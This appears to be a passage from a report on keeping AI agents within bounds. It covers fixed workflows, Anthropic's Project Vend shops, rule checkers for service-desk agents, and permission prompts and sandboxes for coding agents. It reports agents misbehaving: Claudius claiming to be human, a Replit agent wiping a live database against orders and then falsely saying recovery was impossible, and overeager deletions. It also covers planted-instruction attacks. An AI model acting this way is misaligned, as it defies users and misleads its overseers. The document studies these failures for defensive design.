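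The weakest part was the new test. Agentless produced one for 213 of the 300 issues, but when the researchers checked these tests against the developers' own correct repairs, the repairs passed only 94 and failed the other 119. If no patch passes the new test, Agentless relies on the project's existing tests. This fallback doesn't help when a wrong patch passes a faulty test that the correct patch fails.

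Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the limits of the models. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns over a single issue, with many possible actions at each turn. It was also bad at spotting misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil the steps that followed. These were weaknesses of 2024 models, and the case for a fixed routine was likely to weaken as models improved.

### What better models changed

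Later results mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. The benchmark's maintainers compare models using mini-SWE-agent, which imposes almost no structure and, according to SWE-bench, gives the model a command line and a simple loop, with no special tools. In July 2025 it reached 65% with about 100 lines of code. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reached 60.4% with a workflow two months later, so the two designs still had fairly close scores at that point, although they used different models.

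By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, at a cost of $1.29 per task, and two other models above 96%. Using Agentless with Claude Opus 5 instead could therefore raise the score by at most three percentage points.

The choice of scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its loop, also matters less than it used to. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the same model in different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in a scaffold with more tools. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and Google's own scaffold was two points. The survey cautions that its sources did not always use the same settings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison by testing three models in the same three scaffolds on 642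 tasks. The two stronger models' scores varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points across scaffolds. The weakest model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best.

All three of those scaffolds let the model choose the order of steps. They show that strong models depend less on their scaffold, but they don't directly test fixed routines. Such a test has to keep the model the same and change only whether the model or a fixed routine chooses the steps.

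*SGAgent* (2026) compares repair systems that all use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, including a later version of Agentless. The paper's own system, also called SGAgent, is a team of agents that locate the fault, suggest a repair and then write it. It fixed 51.3% of issues, more than any other system compared on that model. Part of the lead held by Agentless's fixed workflow therefore disappeared because people learned to build better agents, even without a better model. SGAgent also keeps a rough order of stages, much like that of Agentless, but leaves the agents free within each stage.

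### Where fixed steps still help

Outside software repair, the results are more mixed. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built both designs for 19 tasks, using the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1) and the same tools. They also tried asking the model once, without tools. The workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate, but not on every task.

| Task | Workflow | Agent | Single question | Cost of 100 cases, workflow / agent |
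|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations from financial reports | 75% | 32% | 62% | $0.12 / $0.95 |
| Tasks in a patient-record system | 87% | 69% | 0% | $0.64 / $0.65 |
| Puzzles about dates | 84% | 93% | 52% | $0.28 / $0.99 |
| Puzzles about a small table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% | $0.21 / $0.54 |

The financial reports suit a workflow because every question needs much the same steps, finding the figures and then doing the arithmetic. Letting the agent plan these steps itself worked worse than asking the model once. The date puzzles vary more, and there the agent's freedom to plan helped. On the penguin questions, both the workflow and the agent did worse than asking once.

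The comparison somewhat favours the workflows. The researchers spent about six weeks on the project and tuned the workflows by hand on practice examples, while the agents got the finished tools and a general-purpose loop. But somebody always has to do that work to build a workflow, so it counts as part of what the design requires. A bigger reservation is that the model dates from 2025, and the gaps may be smaller with the best models of late 2026, as they are in software repair.

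An agent loop can also waste effort on a task that needs only one step. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote single functions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to work as an agent scored 66.6 when it wrote the function directly, 39.6 with ten steps in a loop, and 63.5 with 75 steps. But a smaller version did better in the loop, so the result doesn't hold for all models.

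When the order of steps is known in advance, some designers split the job between ordinary code and AI. A program for simulating landslides and debris flows, described in *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), runs the simulation in ordinary code because those steps never vary, and uses AI to prepare the inputs and process the results. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) fixes all the stages of assigning customs codes to goods. It argues that a stable task gains little from an agent's planning, while fixed stages make results vary less and errors easier to trace. The alarm-handling agent described earlier also did this kind of work, and it made fewer mistakes once its checks were in code.

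Fixed steps do worst when each change reveals the need for another. *Kimi-Dev* says workflows struggle in this situation, and the difficulty can show in the size of their patches. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that workflows typically edited one file and changed 22 or 23 lines, while SWE-agent changed between about 100 and 250 on average. The developers' repairs averaged 38 lines. A short patch is easier for a human to check, but on the hardest issues the developers changed more than 100 lines across two files. A routine that makes one small edit and stops is unlikely to resolve them.

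Fixed workflows no longer have an accuracy advantage in software repair, at least with strong models. They keep that advantage with weaker models and on repetitive tasks with a known order, and they are still usually cheaper.

### Claude's first shop

Running a shop has no such order. In early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on the office chat system. Humans restocked the fridge.

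Claudius lost money. An employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, including a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days.

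At the end of March, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, then claimed to be human and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not say what caused this.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. That willingness could explain most of the other failures. Anthropic also said the agent needed better tools and more careful instructions.

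### Procedures and a chief executive

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) also lists a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a proper web browser, and payment links that let Claudius collect money before ordering goods. A second agent took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise. A third, named Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set sales targets. The business grew to three cities and largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

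Anthropic says that "forcing Claudius to follow procedures" was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, and both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

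Despite the word "forcing", the procedure was an instruction in Claudius's prompt. Nothing stopped the agent from quoting a price without research, so the procedure was not a bound in this report's sense. The shop did have at least one bound. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so a human had to approve every purchase. Software could have enforced the pricing procedure just as easily by blocking any quote until a cost was on file.

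The chief executive agent was supposed to monitor the shop, but it did so poorly. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so a customer who persuaded one with a story was likely to persuade the other.

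Other weaknesses remained. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, after a vote to choose the agent's name.

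Nobody can say how much of Project Vend's improvement came from the procedures, because it was not a controlled experiment. The models, tools, instructions and staff all changed, often at the same time, and Anthropic says there was no clean line between the two phases. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of haggling for discounts. Nobody ran the new model without the procedures, or the old model with them. Anthropic's view of what helped is an informed judgement by people who watched the project, and it fits the financial reports.

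### Later shops

Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who were tougher customers, try both set-ups. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. But Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that after six months the machine in Anthropic's own office was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

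Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses with fewer instructions. A Gemini agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in its first weeks the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and on some days failed to order bread. Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to older orders dropping out of the text the model can process at one time, after which Mona can't take them into account.

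A Claude agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and games. Luna wrote staff attendance rules and then lost track of them. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that for months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but went no further. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

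If an organisation relies on checklists to remember its procedures, an agent that forgets is a bad place to keep a checklist. A few lines of ordinary code could have counted the late arrivals and sent Luna its own rule after the third.

The latest trial gave agents almost complete freedom. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five online businesses. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business began with $1,000 and that no human was allowed to help. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* were as follows.

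| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 lost money, as most human founders probably would have in the first three days of a new business. Over such a short period, ranking by profit mostly favors inaction. The model in first place sold nothing, and an agent forbidden to spend any money would have beaten it.

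### Rules and judgement

A month after praising bureaucracy in its account of the shop, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its models to think and behave and mostly favours judgement over rules. Anthropic prefers to help Claude understand what matters in a situation and let it decide, because rules don't anticipate every case, and following one rigidly where it no longer serves its purpose can do harm. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of working through "rigid checklists". It also expects broad principles to carry over to new situations better than narrow rules do.

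The constitution keeps some firm rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, against things Claude should never do, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass killing. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It favours them, despite their rigidity, when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to try to manipulate the model.

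Discounts at the office shop meet the second and third of those conditions. Claudius's judgement about them was bad, and customers had an incentive to manipulate it. A firm rule on prices therefore made sense by Anthropic's test, even though only a few hundred dollars were at stake.

The comparison with senior professionals is also weaker than it looks. Senior professionals such as airline pilots and surgeons use checklists for the steps that experienced people forget. Employers trust them because of their record in the same kind of work, whereas a model may be excellent at repairing software and very bad at pricing tungsten.

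The best argument for written procedures is that people can inspect them and test each part. Xia and colleagues could measure how often their model, working from file names alone, picked out the files that needed editing (79% of the time), and how many of its tests were wrong, so they knew which step to improve. When an agent takes 40 turns in a different order each time, finding the turn where things went wrong is slow, and the next run may fail somewhere else. Principles are even harder to check. Yuval Shany observes, in an article presented by the University of Oxford, that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, though he credits it with a real contribution to transparency because it is detailed and gives many examples (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

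But people can test a procedure only against the cases they think of. Nobody writing instructions for an office fridge would have included a rule about onion futures. Recognising that the contract was illegal took knowledge and judgement, which a passing employee supplied. A more general rule could still have caught it by limiting Claudius to ordinary sales and requiring it to send every other kind of contract to a human.

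## Customer-service agents whose actions are checked against rules

A language model that changes bookings or issues refunds can break rules that exist only in its prompt, as Claudius could with its pricing procedure. The model usually follows the rules, but when it doesn't, the booking software may still carry out the forbidden request if it is well-formed. A checker, like a post-posed shield, can compare each request with the rules before the software receives it.

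### A simulated service desk

Most of the experiments use a benchmark from the company Sierra, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe in *τ²-Bench*. It simulates the service desks of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agent receives the company's written rules and acts through tool calls, while a second language model plays the customer. At the airline, the agent has six tools for reading a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six for changing it. At the phone company, the customer also has tools, for checking and changing settings on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

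In the airline and shop tasks, an attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information. Sometimes the database should stay unchanged because the customer asked for something the rules forbid. Agents are inconsistent, so the benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 41%.

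In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop's tasks, 56% of the airline's and 34% of the phone company's in a single attempt. Models have improved a lot since then. However, small differences between systems' scores mean little, because the benchmark's simulated customers often make mistakes. Human reviewers found that the customer made a mistake in 47% of the airline conversations, and that in 13% a mistake made the task impossible.

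### How a checker handles a refund

Suppose a shop gives refunds only to the card used for the order, and a customer returning a lamp wants the money on a different card.

1. The agent proposes a refund, giving the order number, the item and the new card.
2. The checker holds the call back and reads the order in the shop's database. It finds who placed the order, whether it has arrived and which card paid.
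3. It evaluates every rule that applies to returns. The customer has logged in, owns the order and has agreed to the return, and the lamp has arrived. But the refund would go to the wrong card.
4. One broken rule is enough to block the call, so the order software never receives it. The checker tells the agent which rule the call broke and suggests the original card.
5. The agent explains this to the customer, who agrees. It then proposes a new call, and the checker starts again from step 2.

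The checker should read the facts from the database. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that agents with a checker handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without one succeeded at most once in 16.

### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls with a program written in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The checker's 45 rules cover the agent's 43 tools at all three service desks. It allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, no rule prohibits it, it meets every applicable requirement, and the checker can evaluate all of this without an error. A missing record therefore blocks the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring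 the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it.

The researchers proved that every call that LeanGuard allows satisfies the rules as written in Lean. They then ran five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks.

| Set-up | Forbidden calls carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | at least 33 | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard, refusal without a reason | 0 | 68.9% |
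| LeanGuard, refusal with a reason and a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each change. The counts of zero with LeanGuard follow from its design, since it passes on only the calls it allows, so the experiment is more informative about the drop in completed tasks. That drop was statistically significant when LeanGuard gave no reasons for blocking calls, but small enough to be chance when it did.

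That average combines different results at the three desks. With reasons, success at the shop fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while it rose by about 2.5 percentage points at each of the other two. The loss at the shop is probably real, because success there also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%, when the researchers ran one of the models four times on a smaller set of tasks. One cause may be a Lean rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own rules and contributed to 158 blocks.

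Most blocked calls needed a correction rather than a final refusal. Across both set-ups with LeanGuard, its rules blocked 1,613 calls.

| What the agent should have done | Blocked calls |
|---|---|
| Used a different tool | 534 |
| Taken an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changed a detail, such as the payment method | 252 |
| Asked for the customer's approval | 185 |
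| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the rules exclude the action | 153 |

Agents rarely met the missing requirement and completed a blocked action. They did so for 5.5% of blocked actions when given no reason for the block and 9.1% when given one. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may recover more often.

Lean can also search for a correction itself. For 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong detail, it found a similar call and proved that the rules allow it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections would send a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search after the experiment, so the agents never received the results. A corrected call would still need the customer's approval, because LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact details of the change.

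### When checks raise the success rate

A checker can also help an agent finish its task. The airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error message and leaves the database wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way.

The researchers wrote four checks in ordinary code and tested them on all 50 airline tasks. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, they did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

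The gains came mainly from tasks in which a check blocked an action. The researchers compared the blocked actions with the benchmark's solutions to see which blocks were correct.

| What the check requires | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| The baggage change follows the allowance rules | 42 | 2 |
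| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

A check must also meet Heiner's reliability condition. The baggage check makes 40 false blocks for every two correct ones, so it is worth having only if a correct block does more than 20 times as much good as a false block does harm.

At the shop, similar checks did not help, because the shop's own tools already reject many forbidden requests. Even when a check is right to block an action, the agent may not find another way. In one airline task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also used the same tasks to write and test their checks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

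Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested newer models on the same number of airline tasks. They compared ToolGuard, an existing set of code checks, with PolicyGuard, their own checker, which uses a language model. The table shows pass^4.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

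Without a checker, Sonnet 4.6 already passed 96% of the tasks that called for a refusal, so ToolGuard could add little there. On tasks that called for a change to a booking, ToolGuard lowered Sonnet's score from 50% to 19% by blocking many legitimate changes. A competent agent gains less from a check, but false blocks still lower its score. The cancellation check never blocked wrongly, so it may remain useful with much better models, while a less precise check becomes harmful.

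### Rules about the conversation

About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as offering insurance or getting the customer to confirm a booking. ToolGuard checks only the proposed call and the database, so it cannot detect whether the agent took these steps. PolicyGuard gives a second language model the whole conversation, the rules and a checklist. Before each change, this model either allows the call or blocks it and sends the agent feedback on what is missing. When the researchers withheld the conversation from this model, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change.

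Such a checker costs more to run than code and offers no proof. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which compares the two kinds, lists one extra model call per proposed change for a model checker and none for code. The second model can also misjudge the conversation. In Kang and colleagues' main tests, it was the same model as the agent, so the two may share blind spots, as Claudius and its chief executive probably did.

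A company can sometimes avoid having to interpret what a customer said by turning part of the conversation into a record. LeanGuard is designed to have the customer confirm a change on a separate screen. Each approval covers only the exact change shown and can be used once. The checker can then look for an approval in its records instead of deciding whether "sure, sounds good" counts as one. In the experiments, a language model simulated this screen and sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly.

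Checking only database changes can also miss skipped steps. An agent helping with a faulty phone may give several instructions before it changes the company's records, or may never change them, so it can skip a diagnostic step without triggering the checker. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) instead turns the rules into a flow chart. Before each of the agent's replies, a separate model identifies where the conversation is on the chart and gives the agent the next step.

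With GPT-5.4 at the phone company, this raised pass^4 from 19% to 61%, while PolicyGuard reached only 20%. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, the agent scored 33% with the flow chart in its own prompt and 68% when the separate model kept track. As with the attendance rules that Luna lost, the procedure worked better when something other than the agent kept track of it. But PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can get through.

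### Only the permissions a task needs

LeanGuard gives the agent the same tools for every customer, whereas *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) narrows the set of allowed actions for each task. It works out the smallest set of tools and resources needed for the user's original request and blocks everything else. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill is not allowed to look up the bank balance first unless the request calls for it. Further rules forbid certain actions whatever the task, or require approval when the facts are uncertain.

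A language model sorts some of the facts into fixed categories, such as whether an address came from the user or from a web page. Ordinary code then applies the rules. Because there are finitely many categories, a program called a solver can check every combination for any that the rules allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the developers revise the rules before using them.

The tests used emails and web pages containing planted instructions, so they measured how well the agent resisted attacks, not how well it avoided its own errors. The limit on tools should still help with errors, because it applies whatever causes the agent to choose a wrong action. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, ActGov cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.6% to 0.7%. But when there were no attacks, the agent completed 60.0% of its tasks with ActGov, down from 76.7% without it.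 Another model, Qwen3.6-flash, completed 66.7% with or without ActGov.

The rules reduced task completion much more when the tasks were unfamiliar. With rules developed on a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. Granting only the minimum permissions requires knowing what a task will need, and Zhang and colleagues say that their method first needs examples of a wide enough range of ordinary tasks.

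### Which rules a checker can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any checker of this kind. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies checkers that must decide whether to allow each action before it happens and cannot undo it afterwards. Ideally, such a checker blocks every violation and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rules. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the checker can recognise that moment from the call, its records and any facts it can reliably look up.

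A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets this condition. If s is the amount the agent has already sent to a recipient today, v is the new payment and c is the limit, the checker allows the payment when

s + v ≤ c

If the limit is $500 per recipient and a recipient has already been sent $450, the check would allow another $50 but block $80. It only has to keep a running total for each recipient.

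By contrast, no such checker can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it cannot retrieve the money, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. A company can get much the same effect by requiring the confirmation first or by making payments reversible for a day.

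Ray also shows that a rule language can be so expressive that no program can always work out whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Languages restricted to simpler rules, such as spending limits and bans on acting after a user withdraws access, avoid this problem.

### When the checker has to use judgement

A rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires someone to decide what counts as personal data. If a language model makes that decision, it will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a harmless email. Making the model stricter reduces misses but increases false blocks. The available information determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of misses, and Ray points out that combining several judges cannot beat that limit unless they add new information.

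Missed violations matter more when an action cannot be undone. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, and an agent attempts 20 forbidden payments, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes through. A shop can reverse a mistaken refund to a customer's account, but perhaps not a transfer to a stranger.

Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions, of which 35 were harmful, and set their thresholds with a conformal method like KnowNo's. To guarantee missing at most 5% of harmful instructions, every judge had to block everything. Any judge would have had to, because Ray set each threshold from only 17 or 18 harmful examples, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee 5% without blocking everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The threshold has to be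 cautious when there are few examples, so a company that wants a guarantee with fewer false blocks has to collect many more examples of violations.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In 389 test cases that Ray ran both with and without a fairly lenient judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the judge, and 22 succeeded only with it. Records of an agent working without a checker can help estimate false blocks, but they can't show how the agent would react to being blocked, so measuring how well the checker works in use requires a live trial.

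### Translation errors and unfinished work

LeanGuard's proof starts from the rules in Lean, but the company wrote its rules in English. A language model drafted the translation, and people reviewed and corrected it. If they left out or misunderstood a rule, the proof would still hold, but the checker would enforce the wrong rules.

Sankar and colleagues looked for such gaps by having a language model compare the conversations with the full written rules. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a checker and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and reasons. Some of the LeanGuard flags were wrong because the model had no access to the company's records. In other flagged conversations, the agent had broken a rule missing from the Lean version, such as one against transferring customers to a human too early. The zero in the first table therefore covers only the rules that had been translated into Lean.

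An action can also obey every rule and still be wrong. If a customer has two reservations that the rules allow them to cancel, the agent may cancel the wrong one, and the customer may confirm the cancellation without noticing. A checker on tool calls also does not examine what the agent tells the customer. In tests where attackers tried only to influence the agent's replies, they succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

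Most failures may not involve a forbidden action. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports 2,640 attempts at business tasks that each included at least one prohibition. The agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but fully completed the task in only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failures, they broke no prohibition. A perfect checker could have stopped a violation in the other 232, but the agent would still have had to finish the task.

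The checker can also fail, so designers have to choose whether a failure blocks the call or lets it through. LeanGuard blocks the call, and 72 of its blocks came from technical faults such as the rounding of prices. Reddy and colleagues' checks let the call through if they crash, which avoids such false blocks but lets the agent act unchecked. Letting the call through may be reasonable for a refund of a few dollars, but blocking it and escalating to a human seems safer for a large transfer.

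### Limiting what the model is able to do

A checker limits a model's actions but not its abilities. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the abilities themselves. They rebuild some of a language model's matrices, the large tables of numbers it calculates with, as sums of simpler parts in a fixed order. They then train the model to work with any number of these parts. For each request, the operator chooses how many parts the model may use. With fewer parts, the model can perform fewer calculations, and the operator can restore the unused parts at any time.

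In tests on small models, performance dropped more on hard problems than on easy ones when the models used fewer parts. Limiting selected parts of a model with half a billion parameters made it worse at chemistry but largely preserved its performance in other subjects. The researchers caution that clever prompts or further training may recover the suppressed abilities, and that the method does not guarantee safety by itself.

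This could suit a service desk, whose agent doesn't need to discuss chemistry. But it could not stop the forbidden refund, because issuing it takes the same abilities as issuing a permitted one. The two calls may differ only in the card number, and telling which card is right requires checking the order.

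## Coding agents: permission prompts and sandboxes

A service desk's software accepts a few dozen kinds of request, so people can write rules for each kind. A coding agent usually works through a command line, a text interface that can start any program on the computer. This lets the agent search files, install software and run tests without a separate tool for each job, but it also makes a short list of allowed commands almost useless as a limit. The command `python` runs whatever program the agent has just written, so allowing only that command still permits nearly everything. Even `find`, which searches for files, has options that delete them or start other programs.

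Agentless avoided the problem by setting the steps in advance, but most coding agents choose their own commands. A safe list for them would have to specify the permitted options and files for every command. In *Agent Sandboxing*, the company behind the Cursor code editor reports that it decided against such a list and built a sandbox, which restricts what commands can access. Other agents ask the user before running each command or have a second model review it, and some products combine these limits.

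### Skilled at the task, poor at stopping

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

The agent could operate a database but judged badly whether it should. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* compares a coding agent to a junior developer who has full control of the machine and "no instinct for when to stop and ask". Lemkin's ban was only an instruction, like Claudius's pricing procedure. As part of its remedy, Replit introduced a real limit by starting to separate live databases from the ones its agent uses during development.

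Anthropic logs similar mistakes by its own agents, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and it started deleting those on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, because the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve.

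### Asking before every command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on permission prompts:

1. The agent proposes a command that would change something or use the network.
2. The program around the agent pauses and shows the command to the user.
3. The user approves or refuses it. Many products also let the user approve that type of command for the rest of the session, as OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes for the company's agent, Codex.
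4. The program runs the command only if the user has approved it.

Permission prompts should be a strong check, since users know best what they want, but users approved about 93% of them in Anthropic's figures from early 2026. That share had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so even careful users will have a high approval rate. But users become careless by approving one harmless command after another. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 50 prompts a day, a dangerous one comes up about once every 20 working days, and it looks much like the harmless ones before it.

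Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that drop, but not why five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have cared less because the computer wasn't theirs.

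Prompts also lead users to weaken the check permanently. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in Python or a similar language, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The F-16's designers feared that a single false alarm would cause the same reaction.

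Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that is drifting off course over several minutes, but is little help against a single command that wipes a database in a second.

### Restricting files and network

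A sandbox limits what a command can affect, so nobody has to work out from its text what it will do:

1. The user or company lists the folders the agent may change and the internet addresses it may contact.
2. The operating system applies these limits to every command, and to any script or program that the command starts.
3. Commands that stay within the limits run without a prompt.
4. If a command tries to reach anything else, the system stops it and asks the user.

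Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Without network restrictions, an agent could send out any file it can read, and if its file access were unrestricted, it could change the system to get around the network restrictions.

In Claude Code, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Cursor's agents stop 40% less often with a sandbox than without one, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The two figures measure different things in different products, but both suggest that agents do much of their work within the small area a sandbox allows. The remaining prompts probably deserve more attention, because they concern actions outside that area.

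Zed, another code editor, now uses a sandbox by default because a sandbox does not depend on the agent's judgement. Its developers say agents cannot be trusted to work out whether the user would want an action. The sandbox keeps agents from writing outside the project's folders, using the network, or changing the folder where the project's history is stored. Protecting the history seems especially useful because it lets the user undo most of the damage an agent does to the files it is allowed to edit.

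A sandbox applies its restrictions regardless of an action's purpose, so it also blocks harmless actions. Without network access, an agent can't leak passwords, but it also can't download a harmless software library, and somebody has to configure each exception. An exception can also permit more than its author intended. Anthropic now treats an approved address as permission to use every function available there, so an agent allowed to read a website may also be able to submit its forms.

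Anthropic chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, which does general office work. Users who aren't programmers can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has shared.

### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model:

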